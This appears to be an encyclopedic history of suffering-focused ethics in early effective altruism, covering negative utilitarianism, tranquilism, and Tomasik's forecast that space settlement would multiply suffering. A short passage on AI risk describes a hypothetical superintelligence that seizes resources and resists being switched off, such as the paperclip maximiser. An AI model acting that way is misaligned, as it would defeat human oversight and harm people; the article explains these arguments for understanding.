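# The suffering-focused strand of early effective altruism and its concern with AI

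## Effective altruism, the rationalists and AI risk around 2013

From around 2013, a group of effective altruists in Switzerland and Germany, together with the American essayist Brian Tomasik, argued that the gravest danger in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the settlement of space was suffering on an astronomical scale. Most people who worried about the far future at that time feared instead that humanity might die out, possibly because of an AI it had built, and so lose a long and good future. The suffering-focused writers accepted much of that reasoning but disputed the assumption that the future would be good.

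Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. In the summer of 2013 it was small enough that most of its organisations could send someone to one week-long meeting near San Francisco. Luke Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) describes what the people there had in common. They cared about others equally wherever they lived, judged causes by their consequences, liked to reason with numbers, and would change careers or redirect their donations as a result. Muehlhauser sorts their work into four areas, roughly from largest to smallest: poverty reduction, "meta" work such as careers advice and recruitment, the far future, and the suffering of animals. He mentions Tomasik once, as an inspiration to the people working on animals.

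In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk), according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. The figures are rough, because respondents could choose several causes and were probably keener than the average member. But concern about the far future was clearly more than a fringe interest by then.

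### The Oxford organisations

Effective altruism got its name in Oxford. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that if he lived like a student throughout his academic career he could pay for some 42,000 cures. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with the philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. According to the EA Forum, it had 64 members after a year, who had pledged a total of $21 million.

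A careers-advice project, 80,000 Hours, followed in February 2011, and the two needed a common legal body before they could pay staff. MacAskill recalls in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people voted on its name in early December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They had not expected the public to notice the name. By February 2013, the community seemed to have standardised on "effective altruism", as Jeff Kaufman wrote in an update to his blog post *A Name for a Movement?*.

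Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. A small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin paid for a few researchers for three years. According to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the group worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and turned in the early 2010s to the dangers of new technology, above all AI. Ord, one of the founders of the giving movement, joined the senior staff and also worked on human extinction.

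Bostrom had been writing about "existential risks" since 2001. These are risks that humanity will go extinct or will permanently and drastically lose its potential, for instance by surviving only under a tyranny that nothing can overthrow.

### The rationalists and MIRI

The rationalists were the community around LessWrong, a group blog that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Its readers studied common errors of human judgement and tried to use probabilities to reason about uncertain things. Many shared Yudkowsky's belief that AI could be extremely dangerous.

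In July 2000, Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The wiki Timelines reproduces the mission statements from the institute's tax filings in its *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and their emphasis changed over time. The institute first aimed to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chance of surviving its own future technology. In 2013 its stated aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, though it kept open the option of building such an intelligence "as necessary".

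In January 2013 the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in April it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Its researchers held four workshops on logic, probability and reflection between November 2012 and September 2013. Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director when his survey of the four focus areas came out that summer, and his position may have influenced his account of what effective altruists believed about the far future.

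The rationalists and the Oxford philosophers were always closely connected. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, and had used the phrase "effective altruist" in a blog post as early as 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. Tomasik posted on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians (people who believe we should bring about the greatest total well-being), as did Ord, MacAskill and Carl Shulman, a researcher close to both camps. The people who disagreed about suffering were therefore already reading one another's work.

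### Why extinction seemed to matter so much

These groups all used expected value to compare actions. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one project is certain to save ten lives, and another has one chance in a thousand of saving a million. The second has an expected value of a thousand lives, so anyone who goes by expected value will choose it, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

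Suppose humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to have a long future, that future has value *V*, and extinction has value zero. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *V*, and an action that raises *p* by a small amount *d* is worth *d* × *V*. If the future could hold ten million billion lives (an invented figure, modest by the standards of this literature), then raising the chance of survival by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

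Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave the argument its best-known form. He wrote that, with very advanced technology, the part of the universe humans can reach could support a very large population living happy lives. Each year of delay in settling it therefore means that lives worth living go unlived. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, by raising the probability that humans settle space at all.

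For example, if a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, with the same amount of good in each, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the total. Raising the chance that such a civilisation comes to exist from 80% to 81% would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of over ten million years would lose. People's choices are unlikely to cause a delay that long, so safety matters far more than speed.

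The EA Forum's article *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use Bostrom's title to mean the loss from extinction or a failed expansion, whereas he meant the loss from delay. It suggests "astronomical stakes" for the broader idea.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who took part in naming the Centre for Effective Altruism, completed his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013. Muehlhauser cited it alongside Bostrom's paper when he explained why many effective altruists thought nearly all potential value lay in the far future.

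Some insiders doubted that this should change what anyone did. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researcher Paul Christiano argued, in Muehlhauser's summary, that work on nearer goals such as poverty might do more for the far future than direct attempts to shape it. In May 2012 Karnofsky had explained at length why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute that became MIRI. In July and August 2013 Peter Hurford published a series of sceptical posts on LessWrong about unproven causes, in one of which he asked how MIRI knew it had a fair chance of success; Timelines lists them in its *Timeline of effective altruism*. These objections are serious, because the whole calculation depends on *d*, and no one in 2013 could measure how much a donation to a research institute changed the probability of extinction. But they concern only *d*, and the critics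 mostly did not ask whether *V* was positive.

### How AI came into it

This argument also applies to asteroids and nuclear war, but AI came to dominate it for a reason that goes back to Yudkowsky's early career. Around 2000 he was writing plans to create a superhuman AI, such as "The Plan to Singularity" and "Coding a Transhuman AI". According to Timelines, he realised some time between then and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

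A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. The worry is that a very capable machine could pursue nearly any goal, including one its makers specified badly, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a machine that planned well would tend to take resources and resist interference whatever its goal. If it planned much better than people do, they could not stop it.

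In Bostrom's fable of the paperclip maximiser, also from 2003, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to humans, but it turns the Earth, and then whatever else it can reach, into paperclips and the factories that make them. In the sum above, that future counts as zero, like an asteroid strike, because the good lives are never lived.

Researchers now use "alignment" for the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. MIRI's term in 2013 was "Friendly AI", and the goal went beyond safety. Muehlhauser wrote that such a system could make astronomical numbers of future people "enormously better off". In this view, AI was both a leading threat to the future and the most powerful means of making it good.

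All this rested on argument, since no such machine existed. The arguments also left open whose goals a Friendly AI should have. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that. Adriano Mannino, one of the Swiss effective altruists, objected on LessWrong that he saw no justification for extrapolating only "our" wishes, because the only non-arbitrary group was the community of all conscious minds. In his view, a chicken's interests count because it can feel, whether or not it can understand ethics, and a machine built on human wishes would protect the chicken only as far as humans cared to.

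### The assumption that the future is good

The argument that a small cut in extinction risk is worth a great deal depends on *V*, the value of a surviving civilisation's long future, being positive. Bostrom's paper assumes this by describing a large population living happy lives, but that is what technology could sustain, not necessarily what would happen.

In July 2013, Mannino challenged an inference in Muehlhauser's article in the comments under it. Muehlhauser had written that many effective altruists valued future people about as much as present ones "and therefore" thought that nearly all potential value lay in the far future. Mannino replied that the second claim does not follow from the first, because one can care equally about everyone who will ever live and still see no moral need to fill the universe with happy people. He thought the conclusion depended almost entirely on the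 belief in creating happy lives. Someone who held that belief would reach Bostrom's and Beckstead's conclusions even while caring somewhat more about people alive today, whereas someone who held only that future people count equally might not. Muehlhauser removed the word "therefore" from the copy they were discussing.

Beckstead joined the discussion and said that in his thesis he had assumed, as he thought most people would, that a future in which humans have great influence would be good. He had made part of the case for the value of creating happy lives, but had not engaged with speculative arguments that the future would be bad. He and Shulman were putting together some thoughts on the subject. He added that his critics could accept his main conclusion, that nothing matters more than making humanity's long-term future go as well as possible, and Mannino said that he fully accepted it.

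Both sides thought that expansion into space mattered enormously, but they disagreed about whether it would be good or bad. They differed partly over the moral question of how much happiness, if any, could make up for a life of misery, and partly over what was likely to happen. One commenter held that a superintelligence with good values, in control of the world, could guarantee a decent minimum for everyone ever born, so expansion need not produce miserable lives. Mannino granted this, but answered that nothing guaranteed that such a superintelligence would arise or that it would be friendly if it did, and that in expectation a population spread across the stars would include an astronomical number of tortured lives.

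The phrase "in expectation" allows the extinction argument's own method to be used against its conclusion. If *V* is negative, *d* × *V* is negative too, so a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival does harm on the same enormous scale as the good it was supposed to do. The writers who founded the Foundational Research Institute that same month wanted to know what an effective altruist should do in that case, and whether there was anything better to work on than preventing human extinction.

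## What suffering-focused ethics claims

Whether the long future has a positive value *V* depends partly on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Some effective altruists had taken positions on that question before Mannino raised it under Muehlhauser's article. Toby Ord was surprised that some of his friends and acquaintances in the movement called themselves negative utilitarians, and on 28 February 2013 he posted an essay on his website to try to change their minds. Writers who disagreed with him were still publishing replies in 2022.

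### The varieties of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight than happiness when they add up well-being. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) classifies their views by how much extra weight they give suffering.

A small example shows how they differ. One possible world contains 1,000 happy people, each at +10, and one person suffering at −50. The alternative is an empty world, which scores zero. A classical utilitarian weighs happiness and suffering equally, so the populated world scores 10,000 − 50 = 9,950 and is far better than the empty one.

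A strong negative utilitarian (Ord's term is "absolute") counts only suffering. On this view the empty world is better, because it contains no suffering and the populated world contains 50 units. Adding a billion happy people to the populated world would not change that.

A lexical negative utilitarian also prefers the empty world here, but considers happiness when two worlds contain equal suffering. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Between two worlds without suffering, a lexical negative utilitarian chooses the happier one, while a strong negative utilitarian is indifferent.

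Lexical threshold negative utilitarians think happiness can make up for mild suffering, such as a headache, but that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering worse than a certain threshold. Their verdict on the example depends on whether −50 is worse than that threshold.

Weak negative utilitarians multiply suffering by some number *w* greater than one. The populated world then scores 10,000 − 50*w*. With *w* = 10 it scores 9,500, and the weak negative utilitarian agrees with the classical one that it is better than the empty world. At *w* = 200 the two worlds are equally good, and above that the empty world is better. Weak negative utilitarians may therefore disagree with classical utilitarians rarely or constantly, depending on *w*.

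A person can also be pessimistic about the future without holding any of these theories. A classical utilitarian who believes that most lives contain more suffering than happiness will rank many populated worlds below an empty one, and might find Brian Tomasik's forecast that settling space would multiply suffering persuasive.

"Suffering-focused ethics" covers all moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, whether or not they are utilitarian. The main statement of the position is *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), published by the Foundational Research Institute, which was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Most of these views are pluralist, meaning that their holders also care about other things. The institute counted its own view among them. Lukas Gloor's *Our Mission*, a former page of its website, states that happiness cannot easily outweigh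 extreme suffering such as torture or severe depression, but the institute also valued happiness, flourishing and people's life goals.

The institute gave four reasons in 2016 for putting suffering first, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy, "but neutral about making happy people". The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the idea with two planets. A traveller could fly to an empty planet and bring a million happy beings into existence, or fly to one where 1,000 beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would help the miserable beings first, although there are far fewer of them.

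People judge the reverse case differently. Most would let 1,000 happy beings become miserable if keeping them happy meant creating a million miserable ones. They seem to give full weight to the suffering of beings who do not yet exist, but much less to their happiness.

The reasoning is that someone who suffers has a problem, whereas someone who was never born has none. The philosopher Christoph Fehige applied this to desires, arguing that creating a being and then satisfying its desires gains nothing, but creating one whose desires go unmet does harm. Peter Singer once similarly compared creating and satisfying desires to taking on a debt just to pay it off. Mannino's reply to Muehlhauser relied on the same idea. In the worked example, anyone who thinks this way counts creating the 1,000 happy people as zero and creating the sufferer as −50, and so prefers the empty world.

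This neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose that creating a fairly happy child and creating a very happy child are both neutral. Each is then exactly as good as creating no one, so the two are equally good, yet the very happy child has the better life. The institute admits the problem in a footnote.

Ord objected instead that the planets example compares helping existing beings with creating new ones, so it may bear only on the value of new lives and not on suffering itself. Someone could accept Narveson's principle and still weigh the happiness and suffering of living people equally. This criticism is fair, but it makes little difference to the argument about the far future, because almost everyone who might live then has yet to be created.

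### Suffering that nothing can make up for

In the institute's next case, you can either die painlessly now or endure the worst possible torture for a week and then enjoy forty years of bliss, with no disturbing memories, inside a machine that simulates experiences. Life in the machine means giving up loved ones and real achievements, so the choice depends only on the quality of the experiences. Anyone who chooses death has judged that forty years of bliss do not make up for one week of torture.

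The institute offers a further argument to people who would accept the deal. A person may choose to walk barefoot over burning sand for a swim. Suppose instead that someone controls a supercomputer that can create conscious experiences. They could use a tenth of its capacity for moments of burning feet and the rest for moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. This is much less obviously worth doing, because whoever feels the sand never gets to swim. People accept pain in their own lives partly out of craving, ambition or a taste for adventure, and the institute doubts that these reasons apply to decisions about separate beings.

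Refusing forty years of bliss doesn't prove that no amount would be enough, however, and Ord argued against any absolute limit. He imagined a series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the one before. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and so is the agony of a million people. A happy year can surely make up for a pinprick. Some finite amount of happiness, perhaps enormous, must therefore be able to make up for a million people in agony.

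Anyone who denies this conclusion has to accept a jump somewhere. Perhaps a barely noticeable increase in pain, or one additional pinprick, makes the suffering infinitely worse. Or perhaps the value of happiness has a limit that no amount of extra happiness can exceed.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) argued that pains might fall into different classes without a sharp line between them, just as some people are bald and others are not although no single hair makes the difference. He also defended a ceiling on the total value of happiness. If all the happiness in the world could be worth at most a million units, it could make up for suffering of 500,000 units but never for suffering of two million. Ord had already listed a ceiling among his opponents' options, so Knutsson's defense doesn't refute him, but it makes the option look less strange than Ord suggested. Ord had also allowed that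 a person might accept one of these jumps if they really needed to.

### Tranquilism

The institute also questions whether happiness is good in itself. In its example, 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. Nobody can save them, but you could press a button to release a harmless drug that would fill them with euphoria. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent. By contrast, nobody would be indifferent to turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony.

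A critic may suspect that we just favour leaving things as they are. If the monks were already euphoric, taking the euphoria away might seem bad. The institute grants that this reframing is somewhat persuasive, but holds that the meditating monks would still be perfectly fine.

*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) built a theory of well-being on this idea. According to tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no cravings, meaning consciously felt needs to change something about the experience. A craving can come from an attractive thought, such as a smoker's thought of a cigarette, or from something bothersome in the present, such as an uncomfortable shoe. Hedonists rate experiences on a scale from bad through neutral to good, but tranquilism's scale has no positive half. An experience is perfect if it contains no cravings, and it falls further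 short of perfection the stronger its cravings are.

Cravings differ from preferences, which a person still has while asleep. Someone at work who longs for the beach has a craving, but if a good conversation with a colleague makes her forget the beach, the problem is gone even though she never gets there. Gloor's theory also implies that pain is not bad if the person feeling it has no wish for it to stop. He cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it.

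If pleasure matters only because it removes cravings, its absence is no problem for anyone without cravings. Deep sleep, death and never having been born involve no cravings, so Gloor ranks them as highly as the best experiences. On this view, adding the 1,000 happy people in the worked example does not improve the empty world, and makes it slightly worse if they feel a minor discomfort, such as pinching shoes.

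Gloor does not offer this as a complete moral theory. He accepts that in one sense an empty world is better than a world of many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but thinks stronger reasons, such as respect for people's goals, can override that judgement.

Gloor answers the objection that pizza is better than potatoes by arguing that someone absorbed in eating potatoes, who wants nothing else at that moment, isn't missing anything. The pizza, he says, is better only from an outside point of view. He has more trouble with the objection that craving and happiness may be symmetrical. If a craving is a felt judgement that an experience should change, happiness may be a felt judgement that it should continue, and whatever makes the craving bad should then make the happiness good.

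Gloor replies that some happy states involve no such judgement. For example, people who feel content after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight off sleep to prolong the feeling. Even if every happy state did involve it, we could still ask whether creating a satisfied craving is worth more than preventing the craving, though he concedes that a hedonist can answer this differently. He also suspects that people who seldom have strong cravings will find the theory less appealing. He published the paper as a draft, and its case rests largely on introspection, which he expects to vary from person to person.

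Gloor and Mannino developed some of these ideas in long discussions between 2011 and 2014, before finding more elaborate versions in Buddhism. *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, an essay on the EA Forum, places tranquilism in a group of theories, several of them inspired by Epicurus, in which greater well-being means only having fewer disturbances.

### Diminishing returns

The institute's remaining reason allows that happiness may be good and new happy lives worth creating. It adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's puzzle, the Repugnant Conclusion. In its version, a civilisation of ten billion people is maximally happy and free of suffering. Its population could be multiplied by a billion, but then everyone would have a good deal of mild and moderate suffering and some moments of strong suffering, though they would still call their lives worth living. Total happiness would be far greater, yet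 most people would probably keep the smaller civilisation. Many of them would also welcome doubling the small population if everyone's life stayed perfect, so they seem to value additional happiness, but less and less as the total grows.

People do not seem to discount suffering in this way. However many beings are already in agony, adding another seems just as bad. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell compared his morality to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. He very much wanted the dirt cleaned off, but suspected that making the painting larger would eventually stop adding value.

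Of the four reasons, this one bears most directly on Bostrom's argument. Multiplying the chance of survival by ten million billion lives assumes that the last billion lives add as much value as the first. If the value of happiness levels off, *V* is much smaller than this calculation suggests, even for someone who expects the future to be good.

The difficulty comes when extra happiness counts for less as the total grows, but extra suffering always counts in full. Suppose a world already contains so much happiness that more is worth almost nothing. Adding ten billion people with wonderful lives and one stubbed toe each would then make the world worse, because their happiness would add almost no value while every stubbed toe would count in full. The institute suggests that minor suffering within happy lives shouldn't add up in this way, but admits that such a rule is hard to formulate. Some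 philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, prefer to accept the larger population.

### David Pearce's influence

Both sides of this debate had read David Pearce, a British philosopher who published *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995. He argues that genetic technology could abolish suffering throughout the living world, among wild animals as well as humans, and replace it with gradations of bliss. Ord used Pearce as his example of a lexical threshold negative utilitarian and quoted his remark that no amount of happiness can notionally justify the horrors of Auschwitz. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) compares five arguments about destroying the world. Knutsson took two of them from Pearce and credited a third to Pearce and the philosopher Dale Jamieson.

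Pearce's influence on the Swiss writers is harder to document. Gloor thanks more than ten people in his paper, including Tomasik but not Pearce, and the institute's 2016 article does not list Pearce in its references. The Swiss writers share Pearce's central belief that happiness in one place does not cancel out agony in another, but they could have got it from Epicurus, Buddhism or Fehige.

In a 2025 interview with William Joy, also titled *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce called himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian and said that happiness matters as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering (Pearce and Joy, 2025). This is stricter than the view Ord ascribed to him, because a lexical negative utilitarian will not accept even a pinprick in exchange for any amount of happiness. Pearce said that negative utilitarians will always walk away from Omelas, the joyful city in Ursula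 Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the torment of one child.

Pearce wants a world of superhuman bliss, not just a grey one without pain. He argues that negative utilitarians have reason to create it, other things being equal, because they want to eliminate boredom, disappointment and even faint regret that life is not better. He calls this "paradise engineering". Under Gloor's theory, there is no reason to add bliss once cravings are gone.

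Pearce shares the intuition that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, but he is cautious about it. He mentions experiments in which starving rats would not cross an electrified grid to reach food, yet crossed it to stimulate the reward system in their own brains. He is also torn about discussing negative utilitarianism at all, because he thinks people of many religious and secular views could support abolishing suffering and worries that talk of his own minority theory puts them off.

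### Ord's objections

Ord's argument from small steps applies only to lexical threshold views, and he made different arguments against other forms of negative utilitarianism. Against the strong version, he imagined a utopia of love and joy without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its inhabitants with no pleasures but muzak and potatoes. A strong negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this.

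A lexical negative utilitarian would prevent it, since happiness breaks the tie. Ord then supposed that one inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds the scent of the rose well worth it. A lexical negative utilitarian must prefer the world of muzak and potatoes if that is the only way to avoid the prick. Pearce's remarks about boredom and disappointment do not help here, because Ord stipulates that nobody in the duller world suffers, yet everyone would be worse off there, including the person who pricked a thumb.

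Ord objects that it isn't clear what the numbers in the weak version measure. In the worked example, "+10" and "−50" have to be on the same scale. If that scale measures moral importance, then a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, and *w* has no role. Ord thinks the scale must therefore measure how much an experience adds to or takes away from a person's own well-being. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. The weak version values this exchange at 10 − 5*w*, which is negative whenever *w* is greater than 2. A weak negative utilitarian who uses such a weight must forbid an exchange that would make everyone better off.

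Knutsson answered that the choice of scale is just as much of a problem for classical utilitarians. The example partly supports him. A weak negative utilitarian who scores the sufferer at −50 and sets *w* at 200 ranks the two worlds the same way as a classical utilitarian who scores the sufferer at −10,000. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how bad that person's life is, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

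He also disputed Ord's everyday examples of worthwhile exchanges, such as exercising at the gym or sprinting for a bus to the theatre. A healthy person may not be suffering at all while exercising. If they are, the exercise probably prevents worse suffering later, so even a strong negative utilitarian could recommend it. This answers the gym example but not the bare exchange of 5 for 10. A suffering-focused writer can respond to that with the institute's point about the beach, that one moment bears the pain and another enjoys the reward. How convincing this is depends on whether one thinks of a life as a series of separate moments, which most people do not.

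Ord also thought that many people who are drawn to negative utilitarianism hold some other view. He suggested testing this with a choice between sparing a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the wretched person, or even hesitates, cares at least partly about helping the worst off, and can do that without ranking suffering above happiness. He did not object to classical utilitarians who concentrate on relieving suffering because it usually does more good. That greatly narrows the practical disagreement about present-day charity, but the disagreement remains wide about the far future, where one can create vast numbers of happy lives without relieving anyone's suffering.

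Ord also claimed that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson cited several who had come close. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family", J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism". Most of these views are qualified or weak versions, and Knutsson acknowledged that Ord's claim may be true of the strong version.

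The idea that suffering weighs more than happiness has much wider support. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* lists Epicurus, Schopenhauer, W. D. Ross and G. E. Moore among its defenders, along with Karl Popper, whose remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* prompted the modern debate. Ord described Popper's call to minimise suffering as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The critique points out that Popper called them the most important principles of humanitarian ethics. Both sides agree that Popper wasn't a utilitarian.

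### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that, if only suffering counts, someone who could painlessly end all life ought to do it, because the dead do not suffer. Almost everyone finds this monstrous and concludes that the theory is false. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955 against his own theory, in which no good can make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958, in the reply to Popper that introduced the term "negative utilitarianism". Ord repeated the objection and added that, if the average life has negative value, much of medicine does harm by saving lives.

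Knutsson, whose 2019 paper became the subject of a dispute within effective altruism, argued that classical utilitarians are in no position to use the objection, though he did not deny that it has force. His reason was that a similar objection applies to their own view. If the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering had a total well-being of 1,000,000, and someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with new beings whose total was 1,000,001, a classical utilitarian would have to say that doing so was right. Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected utilitarianism partly because of an argument like this, but according to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite Smart's.

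Utilitarians have standard answers to such cases: in real life the terrible act would almost never have the best results, or people do the most good by acquiring firm dispositions against killing. Knutsson found that negative utilitarians can give the same answers just as plausibly. He thought the appeal to dispositions fails for both, since each theory still implies that the act would be right if it had the best results.

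He went further and called the classical verdict more objectionable, because people more readily excuse a grave act that prevents harm than one that creates happiness. This argument is less persuasive. One of his comparisons is putting down an injured animal, which ends that animal's own suffering, whereas killing everyone would also kill billions of people who want to live. Part of his case also rests on a belief few people share. He says he has never detected anything above neutral in his own experience, and that even major accomplishments have mainly brought relief.

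His narrower conclusion is stronger, and at least one critic of negative utilitarianism has largely accepted it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, grants that many of the familiar counterexamples have analogues that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so do little to decide between the theories. He offers new counterexamples that he believes have no such analogues. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* maintains that they do, and that the analogues are worse. These parallels don't show that negative utilitarianism is acceptable, and a reader may well take them as a reason to reject both theories.

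The objection does not apply to many suffering-focused views. Someone who gives priority to suffering and also believes in a right not to be killed has no duty to end the world. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that its activism should be non-violent and cooperative, so that people with different values could work together. Gloor distinguished people who already exist, whose goals count against judging an empty world to be better, from beings nobody has yet created, who have no goals to respect. He limited his unqualified claim that adding happy beings is never valuable in itself to the second group.

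## Brian Tomasik's argument that space settlement would multiply suffering

Someone who puts suffering first still needs a forecast to conclude that the long future is bad and *V* is negative, because a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and contain hardly any suffering. Even a strict negative utilitarian would have little against such a future. Brian Tomasik wrote his forecast in 2011, after several years of thinking about insects, wild animals and artificial universes.

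### Tomasik and his website

Tomasik was born in 1987 and grew up in New York State. He told Wiblin in *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (80,000 Hours, 2012) that a speech by the campaigner Ralph Nader in 2000 got him interested in social causes, and that he believed animals could not consciously suffer until he read Peter Singer in 2005. After that he put animals first, because there were so many of them.

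In June 2006, as a 19-year-old student at Swarthmore College, Tomasik wrote to David Pearce to ask about *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Pearce encouraged him to get a website and soon reserved the address utilitarian-essays.com for him. In *History of This Website*, a page on his site, Tomasik describes himself before that year as a "very ordinary utilitarian" who considered creating new happy beings a moral priority. Pearce's writings, and a friend who believed that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering, changed his mind. In 2008 he renamed the site "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because almost everyone supports reducing suffering, whereas "utilitarianism" had a bad reputation in many circles.

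He first published there as "Alan Dawrst", according to the article *Brian Tomasik* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and he used that name in a 2008 interview with The Hoover Hog, a website. Much of the interview concerns very small probabilities of very large harms. He put the number of insects in the world at 10^18. If the probability that insects can suffer were only one in a million, the expected number of suffering insects would be 10^12, more than a hundred times the human population, and he estimated the probability at about 0.2. He had also become a Christian, because he thought any real chance of eternal punishment outweighed any finite disadvantage of believing. He called his beliefs "highly volatile", since he felt obliged to revise them whenever a new argument changed the expected value.

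The interviewer asked about "laboratory universes", the speculative idea that physicists might one day create new universes. Dawrst thought this would be a disaster. He thought simple sentient life was more likely to arise on a planet than intelligent life. Because the smallest animals produce far more offspring than can survive, he expected most creatures in a new universe to die young and often painfully. His argument about space three years later has the same structure, with planets and computers in place of universes.

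Tomasik worked at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, improving Bing's search results. He had argued early on that activists should consider well-paid jobs to donate more, an idea now called earning to give. The EA Forum's article *Brian Tomasik* credits him with the first explicit case for it. Microsoft matched its employees' donations up to $12,000 a year, and he gave that amount every year. According to his CV, he has given about $200,000 in total since 2009.

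His worries about the future shaped his choice of charities. In *My Donations Past and Present*, also on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he recalls giving money in 2009 to the institute that became MIRI, earmarked for a research topic closer to suffering than its usual work. He stopped in 2010 because he feared that preventing extinction might do net harm, and he was unsure whether a "friendly" AI would be any better for reducing suffering than a paperclip maximiser. He went back to funding leaflets and advertisements against factory farming. He told Wiblin that their main benefit was that people who came to care about farm animals might later care about wild ones, whose suffering he considered orders of magnitude greater than all other suffering on Earth. He left Microsoft in October 2013 to do research full time, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*.

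### Who would be in charge

A question from Wiblin prompted Tomasik to write *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). He kept revising it until July 2019, so some of its figures may date from after 2011.

Tomasik begins by doubting that human values would guide the settlement of space. Bostrom had described a future in which competition favours hyper-efficient agents with no interest in fun, leisure or relationships. He thought that only a "singleton", a single agent or governing structure able to control evolution, could prevent this. Tomasik replies that a singleton might have the wrong goals too. It could be an AI built to pursue something people find pointless, or its values could shift as it repeatedly rewrote itself. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who later wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, suggested that an AI that feared competition from aliens might also rush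 to build stronger successors without being able to check that they shared its goals.

Human values would therefore win only if a singleton emerged, did not optimise blindly, kept its values stable, and had designers who cared about more than their own gain. Tomasik does not estimate how likely these conditions are. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 41% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since careful designers are more likely to work on stability, so the true probability could be higher.

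Tomasik disagrees with people who think a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubts that there is such a truth, and sees no reason why a machine that found it would care. Many brilliant people, for example, know what farm animals go through and still eat meat.

### How settlement could add suffering

Suppose people do keep control. Tomasik still expects suffering to grow, and he has four sources in mind.

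The most familiar suffering that settlement could spread is that of wild animals. Settlers might terraform planets, altering them so that Earth's plants and animals can live there, or send out capsules of microbes to seed life on other planets. Tomasik believes that most wild animals die painfully soon after birth, so each planet with wildlife would add to the total suffering. Pearce had hoped instead for "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik objects that nobody has found any such animals, that alien life may be mostly bacteria and plants, and that environmentalists would want to leave it alone. He adds that a capsule of microbes is easier to launch than a probe able to reform an ecosystem.

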